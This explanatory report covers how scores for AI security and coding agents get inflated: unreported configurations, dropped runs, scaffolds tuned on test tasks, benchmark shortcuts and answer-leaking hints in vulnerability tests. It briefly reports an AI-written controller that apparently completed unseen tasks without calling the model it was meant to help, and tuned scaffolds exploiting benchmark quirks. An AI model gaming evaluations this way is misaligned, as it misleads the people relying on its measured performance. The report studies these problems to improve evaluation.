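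Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, made a smaller difference that is harder to interpret. With Claude Code, GLM-5.1 scored 23.3% at its default effort, 25.0% at low, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, it scored 6.7% at low, 3.3% at medium and 18.3% at high. Each score comes from a single run per task, with a standard error of up to six points. Picking the best of four equally good settings would raise the score by up to six points through luck, so the 15-point lead of high over default is probably partly real and partly inflated. High effort was also best without feedback, which supports the view that some of the gain is real.

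One prompt detail had a large effect on a related task, fixing vulnerabilities. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, gave an agent 25 flaws in C and C++ programs. It stopped the original crash in 72% of cases, and in 92% when the prompt included instructions for building and testing the software. The same instructions made almost no difference for programs written in Go, where the build process is more uniform. Two teams could therefore report different scores for the same model on the same flaws without mentioning whether their prompts included these instructions.

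### Runs that drop out of the denominator

A score can leave out failures even when every configuration is reported. An agent may crash, run out of time or return nothing, and the testers must decide whether to count that run. If an agent solves 12 of 40 tasks and crashes on eight others, its score is 30% if the crashes count as failures and 37.5% if they are left out.

Shi and colleagues count only valid trials, meaning those with a recorded score, and they warn readers to be careful when comparing results with different denominators. With the Terminus 2 scaffold, they report one success for Kimi-K2.6 and a rate of 3.7%, which matches 27 valid trials. Out of all 60 tasks, the rate would be 1.7%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 20.7% with the same scaffold can't come from 60 trials either, but it fits both 12 successes in 58 and 6 in 29. Counting the missing trials as failures would lower it to 20% in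 the first case and 10% in the second. The study's main comparison doesn't have this problem, because the seven configurations with Claude Code each had 60 valid trials.

Leaving runs out is sometimes right. Le and colleagues noticed that some of their agent's runs took far longer than the work required. The cause was that Claude Code sent each command to a second model for approval, and because their system could not reach that model, every request hung for about two minutes. An agent that issued 30 commands would lose an hour, so its failure to finish would not be evidence about its skill. They recommend treating such a run as invalid rather than as a failure.

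However, invalid runs are rarely a random sample. The delay hurt most on large projects, where an agent needs many commands, and these are also likely to be among the harder tasks. Dropping those runs would make the benchmark easier. The best remedy is to fix the fault and repeat every affected run, including any that succeeded. Testers who check only failed runs for faults will repeat some failures but still count successes that came from a fault.

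If the testers can't repeat the runs, they can report the full range of possible scores. In the example with eight crashes, the agent would have scored between 12 and 20 out of 40, or 30% to 50%. Readers can then see that the crashes affect the score more than most differences between models do.

### Stopping early and leaving out empty targets

A team can also raise its score by choosing when to stop. Suppose an agent's true success rate is 30% and the team hopes to report at least 40%. If the team always runs all 40 tasks, it has an 11.5% chance of reaching 40%. Suppose it instead checks the score after 20 randomly chosen tasks, stops if the score is at least 40%, and otherwise runs the rest. Its chance then rises to about 26%, though the average score rises by less than two points. Fixing the number of tasks in advance prevents this.

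In searches of real software, leaving out a program where the agent found nothing is equivalent to dropping a failed run. Shi and colleagues also had five models look for bugs in 11 programs, for 12 hours per program, and published the result for every combination. The models found 13 distinct bugs in six programs. None found a bug in the other five, which include the encryption library OpenSSL and the programming language PHP, and one model found no bugs in any program. In 44 of the 55 searches, the model found nothing.

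Counting every search changes both the success rate and the time spent per bug. The 55 searches took 660 hours, or about 51 hours for each distinct bug. A report that mentioned only the 11 successful searches would suggest about ten hours per bug. It would also omit useful information about where these agents struggle, because the searches started from inputs that a fuzzer had collected over 72 hours, which already covered the easy parts of each program. Choosing which bugs to showcase has a similar effect, but leaving out whole programs is harder for readers to notice because nothing in the report indicates that they are missing.

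### Earlier cases in AI rankings and fuzzing

A well-known example of unreported configurations comes from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the scores they chose. Meta tested 27 private variants in the month before it released its Llama 4 models.

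If 27 variants were equally good, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Meta's variants were presumably not identical, so some of the winner's lead may have been real, but outsiders could not tell how much without the other 26 scores. Singh and colleagues point out that nobody guaranteed that the version on the public leaderboard was the one customers could use. They recommend that the Arena permanently publish every submitted score and limit private variants, for example to three at a time. Some of these researchers have submitted competing models to the Arena, which gives them an interest in the outcome, but their argument about selection follows from the arithmetic.

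Fuzzing research had similar problems earlier. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) examined 32 papers and found problems in every evaluation. Nearly three fifths appeared to compare single runs, even though fuzzing is random. The study also compared the fuzzer AFL with a newer version, AFLFast, on the program nm. In one pair of runs, AFL found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and AFLFast about 800. Over 30 runs, the median was 400 for AFL and close to 1,250 for AFLFast, so anyone relying on that single pair would have picked the wrong tool.

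The stopping time could also reverse the result. On the same program, but with different starting files, AFL led by a statistically significant margin after six hours, but AFLFast led after 24 hours. The starting files mattered as much. AFLFast found more than 1,000 crashing inputs in nm when it started with an empty file, but only 24 when it started with a small set of real files. A researcher who tried several starting files and stopping times could have picked results that favored either tool, and the paper would have looked like a normal experiment.

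Klees and colleagues recommended repeated trials, statistical tests, runs of at least 24 hours and counts of real bugs. Three years later, *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!* (2021) examined a set of fuzzer evaluations and found that none used the recommended 30 trials. Only one reported a standardised effect size, which measures how much better one tool is than another. *Prudent Evaluation Practices for Fuzzing* (2024), a review of 150 papers from leading conferences, still found a "surprising disregard" for the guidelines on statistical tests. It also reported that attempts to reproduce the claims of eight papers did not fully succeed.

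AI evaluators should expect the same difficulty. Fuzzing researchers had clear advice for six years, and fuzzer runs cost little more than computer time. Agent runs can cost far more, so evaluators have a stronger temptation to test each configuration only once. The history of fuzzing suggests that good practice spreads slowly unless conferences, benchmark organisers or customers require it.

### What to report

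A team that tries many configurations can correct for the inflation by publishing the number it tried, the spread of their scores, and the winner's score on a fresh rerun. The count should include every configuration scored on the test tasks before the final choice, even those the team abandoned halfway. For the 20 equal configurations tested on the same tasks, a typical report would give scores from about 20% to 40%, an average of 30%, and a score of about 30% for the winner's rerun.

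The spread of scores across configurations shows whether the choice of configuration mattered. If 20 scores have a standard deviation of 5 points, and rerunning one configuration also gives 5, the scores are no evidence that any configuration is better than the others. If the 20 scores instead have a standard deviation of 10, the true rates probably have a standard deviation of about √(100 − 25), or 8.7 points, and most of the winner's lead is real. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest running at least two models in each of two scaffolds to separate the effects of model and scaffold. They also propose a standard card that lists the scaffold's tools, limits, retry rules and checks.

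Rerunning the best configuration takes little compute compared with finding it. After a team has tested 20 configurations, one rerun adds 5% to the compute used. Five reruns add 25%, and averaging them reduces the standard error in the example from 5 points to about 2.2. The team should publish the rerun score alone, because averaging it with the original winning score would keep half the inflation. It should also commit to publishing the rerun whatever the result. If it keeps moving to the next-best configuration until a rerun holds up, it is choosing the luckiest score again.

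A rerun on the same tasks removes only the luck of the original runs, so a claim about other software still needs new targets.

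## Tuning the scaffold on the test tasks

Choosing the luckiest of several finished configurations can inflate a score, but most developers also change their configurations in response to the results. They study the tasks the agent failed, adjust the scaffold to fix those failures, and test it again on the same tasks. A score that rises this way may be far above what the agent would achieve on new software. Rerunning the final version doesn't reveal the problem, because the scaffold is still tuned to those tasks.

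### The tuning loop

A typical loop has six steps:

1. Run the agent on every test task and record the results.
2. Read the transcripts of the failed runs to find out what went wrong.
3. Change the scaffold to prevent those failures, for example by adding a tool or a prompt rule.
4. Run the new version on the same tasks.
5. Keep the change if the score rose, and go back to step 2 until time or money runs out.
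6. Report the last and highest score.

Developers can tune the scaffold by hand or automate the tuning. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes automated versions in which one AI agent reads the transcripts and edits the scaffold while a second model attempts the tasks.

Suppose an agent solves 12 of 40 vulnerability tasks. In two of the failures, the terminal tool timed out while a large program was compiling, so the developer raises the time limit. In three others, the flaw was in code that handles dates, so the developer adds a rule telling the agent to inspect date handling first. The agent now solves 17 tasks, or 42.5%. On 40 new tasks of similar difficulty, the longer time limit should again add about two solved tasks. The date rule helps only if date flaws are common, and it wastes steps on other programs. If date flaws are rare, the agent would solve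 about 14 of the new tasks, or 35%, and less than half of the 12.5-point gain would carry over.

Ding and colleagues found both kinds of change in one automatically tuned scaffold for a small open model on SWE-bench Verified. One change warned the model when an edit had not altered any file, which helps on any coding task. Another warned the model that its fix was too large if the fix added 12 lines or deleted 8. The tuning process took these limits from the agent's runs on the tuning tasks, where correct fixes were usually short. The limits could discourage valid longer fixes on other tasks.

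The tuned scaffold solved 13 more of the 48 tuning tasks than the original. To separate the sources of this gain, the researchers gave the original scaffold as much computation as the tuned one used, then measured how much the tuned scaffold's score dropped without the size rule. Their percentages imply that three of the 13 came from the size rule, three from extra computation, and seven from everything else.

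They applied this method to 25 combinations of model, benchmark and tuning method, of which 21 showed a statistically significant gain. On average, overfitting explained 54% of the gain and extra computation 14%. The 54% includes only the overfitting that an AI reviewer and a human could find and switch off, so the true share may be higher. The figure also depends heavily on the benchmarks, because two of the four had quirks that were easy to exploit. On SWE-bench Verified, the closest of the four to security work, the method found overfitting in only one of five significant gains. Even there, two scaffolds with no detected overfitting did worse than the original scaffolds on new tasks.

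### Why the usual bound fails

For configurations chosen before testing, mathematics limits how misleading the scores can be. Suppose a benchmark's n tasks are a random sample from a larger population, and a configuration's true success rate is its rate on that population. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that the measured score is off by more than e is at most 2 × exp(−2ne²). For M configurations, the chance that at least one score is off by that much is at most M times as large. Setting this total to a small probability d and solving for e gives:

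e = √(ln(2M/d) / (2n))

With 20 configurations, 40 tasks and d = 0.05, e is about 0.29, so there is at least a 95% chance that all 20 scores are within 29 percentage points of their true rates. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the expected inflation from picking the best of 20 equal configurations is much smaller. The bound grows slowly with M, reaching 36 points for 1,000 configurations. Getting it down to five points for 20 configurations would take about 1,340 tasks.

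The bound fails in a tuning loop because each configuration depends on earlier test results. M has to include every configuration the developer might have tested if those results had been different. A score on 40 tasks can take 41 values, from 0 to 40. If the developer would respond to each value with a different change, 20 rounds could lead to about 41^19 different final configurations. The formula then gives a bound of 96 points, which guarantees almost nothing. M could be even larger if the developer reads transcripts, since they contain far more information than the score.

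Tuning on the test tasks can raise a score without any gain in skill. Suppose a benchmark asks whether each of 1,000 functions is vulnerable, and someone who has not read the code submits 101 sheets of random yes-or-no answers. Each sheet scores about 50%, and the best about 54%. The person then reverses the answers on every sheet that scored below 50% and combines all 101 by majority vote. The combined sheet scores about 60%. If all 102 sheets had been fixed in advance, the bound would have put their scores within 6.4 points of 50%, with 95% confidence. The combined sheet exceeds that limit because it was built using the earlier scores.

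### Two ways to protect a hidden test set

Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis, and it has two well-known remedies. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed the first in *The reusable holdout* (2015). The developer can study a development set freely, while a program keeps a second set, the holdout, hidden. For each new configuration, the program compares the scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns only the development score, so the developer learns almost nothing about the holdout. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and subtracts one from a fixed allowance of such answers. When the allowance runs out, the program stops answering.

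The noise prevents the developer from working out the result on any single task. Because the allowance shrinks only when the scores disagree, a developer who doesn't overfit can ask a very large number of questions. In an experiment on random data, where true accuracy can't exceed 50%, repeated use of an ordinary holdout produced apparent accuracy above 60%. The new procedure gave the correct figure of about 50%.

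Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt (2015) designed the second remedy, the ladder, for public competitions. They also described attacks on leaderboards similar to the one with random answer sheets. The ladder rule, written here for scores where higher is better, is:

1. Choose a step size, such as 5 points, and set the published best score to 0.
2. Score each new submission on the hidden test set.
3. If the score beats the published best by more than one step, round it to the nearest multiple of the step and publish it as the new best.
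4. Otherwise, publish the old best again, without revealing the new score.

With a step of 5 points, the leaderboard would probably publish the first random sheet's score as 50%. Another sheet would then have to score above 55% to change the leaderboard, and probably none would in 100 tries. The author couldn't tell which sheets were above average, so the majority vote would gain nothing.

Neither remedy works well for tuning agents on small security benchmarks. The ladder's error bound shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about eight times as many tasks. With 40 tasks and a 10-point step, an agent would need to solve at least five more tasks before the published score changed. Both methods also assume that developers see only scores, but agent developers learn mainly from transcripts, and a test task becomes part of the development set once a developer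 has read its transcript.

### What tuned gains are worth on new tasks

The simplest protection is to keep some tasks unseen until the end. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. They let an automated system tune a scaffold on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best version, and tested it on the remaining 34. The starting scaffold gave the model only a command line.

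| Model | Original scaffold, new tasks | Tuned scaffold, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.4% | 53.0% |
| Average | 63.2% | 63.2% |

Wang and colleagues interpret this as severe overfitting, but tuning gained little even when they tuned and tested on all 89 tasks. The average single-run score rose only from 67.6% to 69.7%. Most of the apparent improvement came from counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded, which gave 79.0%. Five attempts with the original scaffold gave 82.0%, so repetition alone did better than tuning. However, 34 tasks are too few to rule out a real gain of several points.

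Ding and colleagues found larger gains, but these shrank on new tasks. In 13 of 15 cases, excluding one simulated household benchmark, the gain was smaller on held-out tasks than on the tuning tasks. It was less than half as large in eight cases, and in four the tuned scaffold did worse than the original. Using a separate validation set to choose among the tuned versions raised the held-out score in 10 of 16 cases and lowered it in six.

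A tuned scaffold can also become more reliable without solving many more tasks. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) tuned a scaffold on three text-classification datasets. On one of them, which involves predicting criminal charges, tuning raised the single-attempt score by 25 points but the score with 64 attempts per task by only three. With 64 attempts, the tuned scaffold solved fewer tasks than the original on three datasets not used in the tuning, although with one attempt it did slightly better on two of them. In vulnerability research, a gain in single-attempt reliability would be of little use to an attacker who can run an agent 64 times.

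Fitting a scaffold to a single target can also be legitimate. In another experiment by Wang and colleagues, an agent revised its own tools, notes and instructions while playing each of 25 unfamiliar games. With the same limit of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 with these revisions and 43.3 without them. The agent was trying to win the game it was playing, so its tools were meant to fit that game. Likewise, a genuine flaw in a program still counts if the agent found it with a tool written only for that program. A claim about other programs would need a test in which the agent adapts to each new program from the same starting point and within the same budget.

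### Shortcuts that a held-out set shares

Held-out tasks from the same benchmark may share its quirks. LiveMath, one of the benchmarks used by Ding and colleagues, is a multiple-choice mathematics test in which one option often states that another answer is correct but that a stronger result can be proven. This option appeared in 21 of the 35 tuning questions and was right every time. All three tuning methods added a rule to favour it.

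The same option appeared in 53 of the 124 held-out questions and was again always right. A very small model with a tuned scaffold answered all 53 correctly, but only 22 (31%) of the other 71. Its overall score of about 60% made the tuning look successful, even though the model had learned little mathematics. A security benchmark could have the same weakness if its organisers planted all the flaws in a similar way.

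Changing how a benchmark presents its tasks, without changing the tasks themselves, can reveal such shortcuts. *Bad Genius* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did this on 21 held-out software tasks by changing the formatting of the issue descriptions and the order of fields in the tool output. The gain from an existing tuning method fell from 8.57 percentage points to 3.81. The paper's own method, which tests the scaffold against such changes during tuning, kept 10.48 of its 11.43 points. The percentages are consistent with five runs per task, or 105 runs in total, so the existing method's drop would be only five successes. The evidence for the shortcut is therefore weak, but the test takes little work and is easy to copy.

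*Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) tested an agent on vulnerability tasks with original and transformed code. At a budget of $2, the agent succeeded on 63.3% of tasks with the original code. On transformed code, it levelled off at about 41.7% even with twice the budget. The drop doesn't prove overfitting, because the transformed code may simply be harder to analyse. To test for overfitting, a team would have to run the scaffold, before and after tuning, on both versions of the code and see whether the tuned scaffold's advantage shrinks on the transformed code.

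### Models that fit one scaffold

Overfitting can also run in the other direction, when developers train a model on transcripts from one scaffold. In Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, four open models trained for software work each scored lower on SWE-bench Verified with at least one unfamiliar scaffold. Part of this has nothing to do with training, since one of the untrained base models also fell from 29.0% with OpenHands, a popular open scaffold, to 8.0% with the minimal mini-swe-agent. The gain over the untrained model is a fairer measure:

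| Trained model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | +23.6 | +21.0 | −10.0 | +29.6 |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | +24.5 | +19.2 | +8.2 | +6.4 |
| SERA-32B | +25.2 | +10.2 | +17.4 | +18.4 |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | +21.5 | +27.6 | +7.8 | +7.6 |

(Gains are in percentage points.)

The developers of the first two models trained them on OpenHands transcripts. Those models gained an average of 24 points with OpenHands and 12 with the other three scaffolds. The 10-point loss occurred because OpenCode couldn't read the format of SWE-Lego's tool commands, so most runs contained no usable action. The OpenHands scores for the trained models and one of the two untrained ones had been reported previously. Thangarajah and colleagues ran the remaining tests, so some of the difference may reflect who did the testing.

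These results are from software repair, but a security company could face the same problem. If it trains a model on transcripts from its own scaffold and sells the model alone, customers who use another scaffold may get only part of the advertised improvement.

A more direct failure is to put test material into the prompt. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an independent ranking of AI agents, found a tau-bench agent whose worked examples overlapped with the benchmark's test tasks. A high score may then show only that the model can follow an answer it has already seen.

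### Three security benchmarks

The best-known early gains in security came from Google's Project Naptime, the forerunner of Big Sleep. In June 2024, the Naptime team reported raising the top scores on Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark from 0.05 to 1.00 for tests that require an input to overflow a program's memory, and from 0.24 to 0.76 for harder memory-corruption tests. The announcement included no separate held-out score.

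Even so, much of the gain was probably general. Meta's original test asked models to answer from a prompt alone, while Naptime gave them a code browser, a debugger, a way to run Python scripts, automatic verification and several independent attempts. A human researcher would want most of those on any program, so the original scores were low partly because of underelicitation. Big Sleep's later discoveries in real software also show that the approach could work outside the benchmark, though not how often. Meta has since released newer versions of CyberSecEval, and a test on which agents score 1.00 can't measure further progress.

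In December 2024, Palisade Research reported in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* that a simple agent had solved 95% of InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level security puzzles. Earlier teams had reported 29% and 72%. Palisade used prompting, ordinary tools and multiple attempts. The 95% covers the whole benchmark, including any puzzles used during development, so it isn't a held-out score. Because the agent's design was simple, its tools would probably help on similar puzzles, but it might not score 95% on them.

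InterCode-CTF is now mainly of historical interest. Even Cybench, whose puzzles are harder, no longer separates the best models when they get three attempts and hundreds of steps per puzzle. Mayoral-Vilches reports that the strongest models solve more than 80% of the 33 puzzles in his company's version of Cybench.

The third case involves 104 web security challenges that XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, published in 2024. Other developers have since reported nearly complete scores on them. Keygraph, for example, reported that its agent Shannon solved 100 of the 104 when it could read the applications' source code. All the challenges are public, so developers can study them while building an agent, and an outsider can't tell from a score how much a developer did this. The 95% confidence interval for 100 successes in 104 is about 90% to 99%, so the set can no longer distinguish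 between good agents even if nobody has overfitted to it.

### Freezing the protocol before the test

Freezing every setting before the first test run prevents the results from influencing the design. Mayoral-Vilches says he froze the protocol for his October 2026 tests in advance. For the Cybench subtasks, he fixed the small budget described earlier. For tests in which the model makes a single security decision, such as whether an email is phishing, he also froze the prompts, decision thresholds, random seeds and hashes of the input data.

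For some of these tests he kept separate data for development. In one, where the task is to judge whether pieces of Java code are vulnerable, he used 250 cases to fit the decision rule, 124 to choose its settings and 251 for the final test. He also grouped cases built from the same template, so near-copies would not end up on both sides of the split.

The freeze was less complete for Cybench. His team already knew the benchmark's general behaviour from earlier tests. The team also applied a new rule for reading answers to transcripts that already existed. The rule raised one rival model's score from 4 of 171 subtasks to 9, so it wasn't a trick to make the company's own model look better. He also released the strongest version from the final stage of training. If the team judged strength by Cybench scores, the published 21.1% would include some luck from that choice. The training data excluded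 Cybench, according to a check by task name.

The checker also needs to be frozen. *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark for finding flaws in 13 mobile applications, uses 495 automatic probes to detect whether an agent has broken a security rule. It lists the probes that its developers edited after they were triggered during a scored run. Correcting a faulty probe is reasonable, but readers need to know about it because it can change which agent looks better. The most reliable solution is to rerun every agent with the corrected probes.

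Another approach is to block access to the test tasks. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which measures how well AI models tune scaffolds, does this for the entire search. It also limits how many evaluations each model can run and keeps a copy of every scaffold version the model tries.

### When there are few tasks to hold out

Developers can reasonably reply that security benchmarks are too small to split. Cybench has 40 puzzles, and making more is slow because someone has to build a vulnerable program and confirm that it is solvable. Suppose a team develops its agent on 20 puzzles and tests it on the other 20. If the agent solves nine in the first half and six in the second, the drop from 45% to 30% could be overfitting, but chance alone would produce a drop at least that large about one time in five. The team has also developed its agent on half as many puzzles, which may have made the agent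 worse.

This is a good argument against relying on a small held-out set, but it doesn't make the development score more informative. If the team had used all 40 puzzles for tuning, it would have no evidence of performance on new ones. A team can also get more evidence from a small benchmark.

An automated tuning process can be restarted from the original scaffold. The team divides the 40 puzzles into four groups of ten and runs the process four times, each time tuning on 30 puzzles and testing on the group left out. Each puzzle is then tested once, with a scaffold that was tuned without it. The average result estimates how well the tuning process works, even though the process produces four different scaffolds. Human developers can't do this properly because they can't forget the puzzles they have read. An AI that edits scaffolds may have a similar problem if it saw the benchmark in training.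 Ding and colleagues suspect that such exposure explains how one model could write a controller that completed 93% of unseen household tasks without calling the model it was supposed to help.

Developers can also tune on several benchmarks at once. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) draws each batch of training tasks from five benchmarks in different fields, so a change has to work for all of them. It tests the result on held-out tasks and on five benchmarks that the first stage of tuning did not use. Few fields have that many benchmarks, but a security team could tune on puzzles and test on known flaws in real software.

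Newly disclosed vulnerabilities are another source of test tasks. A team can freeze its agent and test it on flaws disclosed afterwards, using the version of each program from before the fix, so the developers can't have fitted the scaffold to those flaws. Setting up each program and its checker takes work, but the supply of tasks doesn't run out because researchers constantly publish new vulnerabilities.

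A team that can't do any of this can still accurately report how many of the tuning puzzles its agent solves, as long as it doesn't claim that the agent would solve other puzzles at the same rate.

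## Hints that come from knowing the answer

A score can be too high even if nobody tuned the agent on the test tasks, because the tester may have given away part of the answer. Testers checking whether a model can find a published flaw usually start from the fix, which shows where the flaw was. They can then give the model the right file, the right function or even a description of the bug. Someone searching new software has none of these hints, so success with them is weak evidence that the model would have found the flaw on its own.

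### What each hint removes

One of Mythos Preview's showcase discoveries was a flaw in the code that FreeBSD uses to authenticate requests for files shared over a network. It illustrates how much work each hint saves:

| What the system receives | What it still has to do | Size of the search for the FreeBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|
| The whole codebase | Choose a file, find the function, recognise the flaw | 7.5 million lines in about 35,000 files |
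| The right file | Find the function, recognise the flaw | 1,653 lines |
| The right function | Recognise the flaw | About 60 lines |
| A description of the flaw | Confirm it or build an exploit | One missing check |

The first two sizes come from Fort's *System Over Model* (2026), and the third from the instructions in Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*.

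Naming the vulnerable file cuts the code to read by a factor of about 4,500, and naming the function cuts it by a further factor of almost 30. If carefully reading the 60-line function costs one cent, reading the file costs about 28 cents and reading the whole kernel (the core of the operating system) costs about $1,300. The hints also remove most of the safe code that could cause false alarms.

A tester who supplies only flawed code also reveals that there is something to find. *Antares* (2026) avoids this by warning the agent that the flaw may already be fixed, in which case it should report nothing. The agent is given a whole codebase, a general class of weakness, and 15 commands to explore the code. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (2026) notes that conventional bug-finding tests assume the bug exists, and that results on security tasks change sharply with the amount of information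 supplied.

Even the name of the software can be a hint, because a model may have read about its flaws during training. *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026) tested agents on flaws in the rules that programs enforce, such as who may see which file. The agents succeeded in 21.25% of runs when researchers hid the software's identity and 40.83% when they didn't. On one program, Copyparty, success rose from 2 of 12 runs to all 12.

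A full description of the flaw is the most helpful hint. In 2024, Richard Fang and colleagues reported that a GPT-4 agent exploited 87% of a set of published flaws when it had the public description of each one, but only 7% without the descriptions. The set contained 15 flaws, so the agent exploited 13 with descriptions and one without. It appears to have succeeded on a flaw if at least one of five attempts worked, which would make the 87% a pass@5 figure. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the test measured exploitation rather than discovery alone. But on its own, the 87% figure mostly describes what the agent could do after someone else had found the flaw.

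### AISLE's test of small models

On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, AISLE published a test suggesting that much cheaper models could do a lot of the same analysis. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company extracted the relevant code for two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight models, most of them small and openly available. Each model received one request and had no tools.

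The FreeBSD function copies credentials that arrive over the network into a fixed-size buffer without checking that they fit. In *rpcsec_gss*, the note accompanying the fix, the developer markj (2026) writes that an attacker without an account could use this flaw to run code on the machine. All eight models found it, including one with 3.6 billion active parameters that costs $0.11 per million tokens.

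The OpenBSD flaw is in code that tracks which data the other computer has received. The code doesn't check where a reported range starts, and because the numbers wrap around after reaching their maximum, a carefully chosen value can pass two contradictory tests and crash the machine. Only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the whole chain of reasoning, while Kimi K2 recovered part of it. Qwen3 32B had rated the FreeBSD flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but it called the OpenBSD code robust.

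The models were given more than the function's code. For FreeBSD, AISLE explained that the function handles credentials from the network and that the length value comes from the incoming packet, which is half of the flaw. For OpenBSD, the prompt included the hint to "consider wraparound behavior", which is what makes this bug hard to see. Fort acknowledges both points and calls the results an upper bound on how the models would perform in a fully autonomous scan.

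AISLE's questions about exploitation also contained hints. It told the models which defences were missing, and later told them how little data the attacker could send at once and asked how they would get around this limit. None proposed Mythos Preview's solution of splitting the attack across several requests. Some suggested alternatives that AISLE considered plausible but didn't test. Discovering the limit is part of writing an exploit, so even a correct answer would have shown only some of the necessary skill.

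### The same function after the fix

The eight-out-of-eight result could not show whether the models recognised the flaw or would have called any similar code vulnerable. Chase Brower, a reader, checked this by giving GPT-OSS-20b the fixed version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a vulnerability. Fort called this a fair test. On 9 April, he added results for six models, each with three runs on the flawed code and three on the fixed code:

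| Model | Flawed code, correct runs | Fixed code, correct runs | Total out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A program that always answers "vulnerable" | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The last row shows a hypothetical program that never reads the code. It scores 100% on the flawed half, 0% on the fixed half and 50% overall, and three of the six models have the same scores. The six models together were right in 18 of 18 runs on the flawed code and 6 of 18 on the fixed code.

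The three models can do more than that program, because in the original test they explained the overflow and calculated roughly how much space was left. But they failed to recognize that the fixed code prevents it. In most of the false alarms, they wrongly claimed that a negative length could pass the new check. FreeBSD stores the length as a number that can't be negative.

In the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter compared the test to telling a needle from a single straw, rather than finding it in a haystack. False alarms matter much more when a model has to search a whole codebase. At a rate of 12 in 18, the roughly 130,000 function-sized pieces of the FreeBSD kernel would produce about 86,000 false alarms. The real number would be lower, because most ordinary code looks less suspicious than a function with a dangerous copy,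 but even a hundredth as many would be hard for a small team to review.

GPT-OSS-120b was the only model to get all six runs right, but its three correct answers on fixed code are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 29% to 100%. It also failed another of AISLE's tests, a short piece of Java that looks open to a database attack but is safe. GPT-OSS-20b, which raised a false alarm on the fixed FreeBSD function every time, got the Java test right. So neither model can be relied on to recognise safe code in general.

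### The right file but no description

*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (David and Gervais, 2026), a study from University College London, gave models less help. It tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview that had public fixes. Each model received the file containing the flaw (two files for FreeBSD) and tools for reading and searching the code, but no internet access. The prompts left out the flaw's public identifier, the fix and any description of the cause. Each model made three attempts per flaw, and a person compared its reports with the public fix.

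| Flaw | GPT-5.5 | "Claude Opus 4.7" | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, network acknowledgements | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| FreeBSD, network credentials | 3/3 | 1/3 | 0/3 |
| Linux, coordination between programs | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| FFmpeg, H.264 video | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| FFmpeg, MPEG-TS container | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| FFmpeg, JPEG-XS video | 2/3 | 0/3 | 0/3 |
| Total | 5/18 | 1/18 | 0/18 |

GPT-5.5 also found the MPEG-TS flaw once while working on the JPEG-XS task, because both flaws are in the same file. David and Gervais count the attempt as a failure on the JPEG-XS task but count the flaw as a third distinct one found.

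The table puts the Claude model's label in quotation marks because it doesn't match the identifier the study gives. The study lists the exact models as gpt-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, kimi-k2-0711-preview and claude-opus-4-20250514. The last is Anthropic's identifier for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, about a year before Opus 4.7. If the identifier is correct, the 1/18 result isn't evidence about Opus 4.7. David and Gervais saved the raw responses from the model providers, which should show which model they used.

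Kimi K2 did much better when it was given the function and the context. It flagged the FreeBSD flaw every time in AISLE's tests, which supplied both, but when given the whole file it reported other suspected problems in the same code and never this one. The missing hints may not explain the entire gap, because the tests also used different prompts and AISLE doesn't specify which version of Kimi K2 it used.

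Besides the file, the study still gave the models a prompt listing bug patterns to look for, including reserved values that collide with real data, counts that ignore the remaining space, stale buffers, and inconsistent flags when code hands over a waiting task. These patterns closely match four of the six flaws. The prompt never linked a pattern to a particular file, but its writer seems to have known what the answers looked like. Even so, the models identified only one of those four flaws when it was the assigned target.

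### Why a low score can be misleading too

David and Gervais don't claim to have refuted Anthropic, and they point out that Anthropic's search was much larger. The gap between their results and Anthropic's could come from the model, the prompts, the budget, the checking or human choices that Anthropic didn't disclose. They also didn't run any of their tests on Mythos Preview.

The budget was small, with each stage of an attempt limited to 20 turns, 30 tool calls, 250,000 input tokens, 20,000 output tokens and 15 minutes. By comparison, McFadyen and colleagues found that success rates were still rising at 50 million tokens per run. The 18 GPT-5.5 attempts cost about $61, or $3.40 each.

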